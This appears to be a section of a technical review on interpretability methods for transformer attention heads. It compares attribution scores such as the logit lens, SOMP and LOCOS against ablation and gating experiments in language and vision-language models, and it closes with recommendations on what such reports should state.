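The researchers tested toxic language with two collections of prompts that tend to elicit offensive text, RealToxicityPrompts and Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity. A separate classifier judged whether Mistral's responses were toxic. The table gives the number of toxic responses as a fraction of the number without intervention. For random sets, it gives the median.

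| Prompts and number of heads | SOMP | Logit lens | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RealToxicityPrompts, 8 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, 16 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, 32 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.13 |
| Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity, 8 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity, 16 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity, 32 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

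The logit lens does slightly better than SOMP in one row and comes close in several others. The researchers also counted toxic words that they had left off the list used to select heads. On RealToxicityPrompts, reversing 8 heads left this count almost unchanged with either selection method (1.00 and 0.99 of its original value). Reversing 32 heads chosen by SOMP reduced the count to 0.72 on the first collection and 0.56 on the second.

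A model that produced gibberish would score well on both of these toxicity measures. The caption experiments are more convincing because they also measured text quality.

### Words in captions and digits in images

Basile and colleagues reversed 16 of LLaVA-NeXT-7B's heads while it wrote captions for photographs. They then counted the words for colours, sentiments and quantities, again expressing each count as a fraction of the original count.

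| Words counted | SOMP | Logit lens | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colours | 0.18 | 0.76 | 1.15 |
| Sentiments | 0.10 | 1.23 | 1.32 |
| Quantities | 0.10 | 1.08 | 1.03 |

In one caption, a dachshund in a pink sweater became a dachshund in a sweater. With the SOMP heads reversed, the captions kept 83 to 98% of their original score for agreement with human captions. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because human captions also mention colours and numbers.

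Random reversal raised the median number of colour words by 15%, so 0.18 is most fairly compared with 1.15. Against that baseline, reversing the logit lens heads also reduced colour words, but by much less, and it did not reduce quantity words.

The researchers also multiplied the outputs of the same number of heads by 5. Sentiment words rose to almost five times the original count with SOMP and 1.13 times with the logit lens. Colour words rose to 1.39 times with SOMP and 1.27 times with the logit lens. These increases are useful evidence because general damage could easily make a kind of word disappear but is less likely to make it more common. Amplifying 32 of the logit lens heads for quantity did cause general damage, reducing quantity words to a third of the original count and the caption score to about half.

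On image classification, the comparison depends strongly on the number of heads. The table shows accuracy after a reversal as a fraction of the original accuracy. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN house numbers, and DTD textures.

| Images and number of heads | SOMP | Logit lens | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 8 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, 16 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, 32 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
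| SVHN, 16 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| DTD, 8 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| DTD, 32 | 0.58 | 1.02 | 0.96 |

With 32 heads, SOMP and the logit lens look equally good on MNIST, probably because accuracy is already close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. The large gap at 16 heads is better evidence of which method finds the important heads first. On DTD with 8 heads, intervening on the logit lens heads reduced accuracy slightly more than intervening on the SOMP heads, but neither result differs much from choosing heads at random.

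Reversing randomly chosen heads can also lower accuracy. On satellite images, reversing 32 random heads cut accuracy to 0.74. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has fewer heads, the same test on traffic signs cut it to 0.38. Without this comparison, one might have taken much of the damage from reversing selected heads as evidence that they are specialised.

The comparison has two weaknesses as a test of the logit lens. The random sets match the layers of the SOMP heads, so the logit lens heads have no matched control. The mean logit also favours heads with large outputs, while SOMP's explained share doesn't. A centred logit lens score divided by the length of the output might have found more specific heads, but the researchers didn't test one.

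### Contributions from the relevant passage

Restricting where a head's contribution comes from can also make a score more specific. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* introduces LOCOS, a method for finding heads that retrieve answers from one sentence hidden in a long text. Answering requires understanding that sentence. For example, the sentence might say that Yuki lives beside the Eiffel Tower, while the question asks who has been to Paris.

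Let $\phi_j$ be the part of a head's contribution to the correct token that comes from position $j$. If the relevant sentence $R$ has $m$ of the $N$ tokens, the score for one answer token is

$$S=\sum_{j\in R}\phi_j-\frac{m}{N-m}\sum_{j\notin R}\phi_j .$$

The second term is the average contribution from a stretch of the remaining text as long as the sentence. In the researchers' illustrative example, a sentence of 12 tokens contributes 4.7 and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total. The score is 4.7 − 0.23, or about 4.5. The total contribution of 63 would mostly reflect the irrelevant text. A head that adds the same amount from every position scores zero, so the subtraction removes a general preference for common tokens.

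To test the scores, the researchers ablated the highest-ranked heads in six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They replaced each head's query vector with an average one, so that its attention no longer depended on the content of the current token. A head ablated this way still writes an output, which is roughly an average over the text.

Qwen3-8B originally scored 0.401 on a measure of overlap with the right answers. Ablating the 50 heads that LOCOS ranked highest reduced this to 0.000. Ablating the same number of heads chosen by the best earlier method, which looks for heads that attend to a token and copy it, left 0.292, and ablating random heads left at least 0.358. A version of LOCOS that used attention weights instead of contributions left 0.148, so what the heads write added useful information here. In Gemma-3-27B, however, with 20 heads ablated, the attention-weight version reduced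 the score to 0.118, while LOCOS reduced it only to 0.369.

One objection is that the result is circular, because removing heads that raise the right token must lower that token. The researchers reply by ablating the lowest-ranked heads, which they describe as contributing strongly to the right answer from irrelevant text, and find little effect. This control is less conclusive than it seems, because a head that lowers the right token from the relevant sentence also gets a negative score, and removing it shouldn't hurt.

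The off-target tests are stronger evidence. Under the same ablation, the models could still recall facts from training and do arithmetic, so the heads don't simply support whatever answer is right. The ablation also damaged performance on texts that the researchers hadn't used for scoring. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy on questions that combine several paragraphs fell from 0.55 to 0.08. But across six models and two such benchmarks, ablating the LOCOS heads did the most damage in only six of twelve cases.

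The result applies to the heads as a group. In two models, the researchers also measured each head's individual effect by copying its output from a run with the relevant sentence into a run without it. The ten heads with the largest individual effects included only two of the ten highest-ranked LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B.

### A Sudoku model in which both measurements agree

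The clearest agreement between attribution and intervention for single heads comes from *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, which examines a small, eight-layer transformer that solves Sudoku puzzles. According to direct logit attribution, heads like the one described earlier lower the logits of digits already present in their rows, columns or boxes. If the model uses this effect, removing such a head should make forbidden placements more likely, but only in the part of the grid that the head covers.

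The researchers replaced the output of three heads with its mean over 1,280 puzzles and measured the logits of forbidden placements.

| Head | Area it covers | Change in that area | Change in a comparable area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 4, head 6 | Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Layer 5, head 8 | Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Layer 6, head 3 | Central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

The predicted sign and place were correct for all three heads. This agreement is informative because later layers could have cancelled the effect. The comparable area is also a good control because it comes from the same run and concerns the same kind of placement.

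In the last MLP layer, the researchers found 91 neurons, each of which activates when only one digit remains possible in a particular cell. Each neuron raises the logits of all nine digits for its cell, by 3.00 on average according to its output weights. Ablating the neurons for one cell lowered the logit of the correct placement by 11.4, while the logit of another forced placement on the same board rose by 0.66.

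No later layer can respond to these neurons, so the two figures should nearly match. They probably differ because 3.00 is the effect per unit of activation, and the selected neurons' average activation rises by more than 3 when only one digit is possible. Comparing output weights with an ablation requires multiplying the weights by the activation first.

These conditions are favourable because the vocabulary consists almost entirely of placements, the rules define exactly which placements each head should affect, and the model does only one task. The results show that attribution and ablation can agree closely, but not how often they do in a general language model.

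### When a single head makes little difference

In larger models, removing one head often changes very little. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, asked ten models to name the main object in a picture. They ablated one head at a time by replacing the image information it could read with an average. In 80% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference. That would still be about fifty times an equal share among the model's 1,024 heads, but few single ablations stand out enough to identify the responsible heads.

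The researchers then ablated many different groups of heads and fitted a linear model to the results:

$$\hat\pi(x)=b+\sum_k\theta_k x_k .$$

Here $x_k$ is 1 if head $k$ is intact and 0 if it is ablated. The predicted centred logit of the right answer, $\hat\pi$, is rescaled to run from 0 with all heads ablated to 1 with all intact. The coefficient $\theta_k$ measures head $k$'s average effect across many combinations of other heads. In every model tested, the linear model explained more than 77% of the variation on average.

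Fitting a linear model to scores from ablating different combinations of heads can detect interchangeable heads, which single ablations miss. If either of two heads alone is enough for the right answer, the score is 1 unless both are ablated. Ablating one head therefore leaves the score unchanged, but a linear fit to all four combinations gives each head a coefficient of 0.5.

The coefficients also identified useful heads more efficiently than attention weights or single ablations did. Switching heads on in order of their coefficients restored 80% of the answer's rescaled logit with fewer heads. The researchers had to switch off considerably more heads to push the logit below 20% than they had to switch on to restore it, which suggests that many heads are redundant. These results show that a small effect from a single ablation is weak evidence against a logit lens reading. They don't show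 that such readings are wrong, because the researchers didn't compare them with the coefficients.

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) question whether a head has a fixed causal role. They multiplied each head's output by an adjustable gate between 0 and 1 and trained the gates, but not the model, to predict the right answers. They then trained the gates twice more, once with slight pressure to keep heads and once with slight pressure to remove them. They call a head facilitating if it stays on despite the pressure to remove it, interfering if it stays off despite the pressure to keep it, and irrelevant if its gate simply follows the pressure.

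The researchers repeated this with ten random seeds for four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Across all tasks, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one run, but few had the same role every time. On questions about syntax, 68 to 73% of heads were facilitating in at least one run, depending on the model, but at most 1.5% were in all ten. Results were more stable for mathematics, where 18 to 38% of heads were facilitating in every run.

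Interchangeable heads could produce much of this variation. If either of two heads is enough, pressure to remove heads will switch off one of them, and which one may depend on the seed. Switching off one head can also turn another from useful to harmful, if the second head lowers a logit that the first raises too far.

The figure for "at least one run" is high partly because there were ten chances to cross a threshold. Nam and colleagues also found that heads already identified by swapping outputs between prompts tended to have high facilitation scores in at least one run, so the roles aren't arbitrary. In practice, a causal claim about a head should state which other heads were active during the test.

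### A verdict on one head

In an invented example, an analyst has found that a head adds about 3 to the logits of countries on country prompts and about 3 to the logits of months on month prompts. To test whether the model uses both contributions, the analyst writes 200 new prompts of each kind, plus 200 neutral prompts that call for neither, and replaces the head's output with its mean over a separate set of neutral prompts. The other 31 heads in the layer serve as controls.

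| Prompts | Predicted change in the attribute's logits | Measured change | Median for control heads | Accuracy before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country | −3.0 | −1.0 | −0.1 | 92%, 91% |
| Month | −3.0 | −2.8 | −0.1 | 90%, 74% |
| Neither | No target attribute | No target attribute | No target attribute | 85%, 84% |

The month result supports the claim. The logits fell almost as far as predicted, accuracy fell by 16 points, and results on the neutral prompts hardly changed. If accuracy on neutral prompts had also fallen by 16 points, the head would still have mattered, but there would be no evidence that its role was specific to months.

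For countries, something compensated for two thirds of the loss, and a one-point drop on 200 prompts is too small to distinguish from chance. Suppose the stored contributions show that a head two layers later now adds 1.8 more to country names than before. The analyst then removes both heads on a fresh set of prompts, and accuracy on countries falls to 70%, compared with 90% when only the later head is removed.

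The head writes countries and months about equally strongly when the prompt requires them. The model depends on this head for months, but a later head can largely replace it for countries. A dataset with 80% country prompts would have suggested the label "country head", which leaves out months.

### What a report should state

A reader can judge an attribution only if the report gives the following information:

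- The prompt mix, with the number of prompts for each attribute, any text that all prompts share, and any filtering by whether the model answered correctly.
- The complete token list, including how the analyst handled leading spaces, ambiguous words and words that consist of several tokens.
- The aggregation rule, including the token position, the normalisation, any centring, and whether the score is a mean, a count or a share of variance.
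- The controls, with the exact intervention, the positions it covered, the number of heads, and the spread of results for random heads from the same layers.
- The off-target effects, measured on the same scale as the target effect, along with the quality of any text the model generates.
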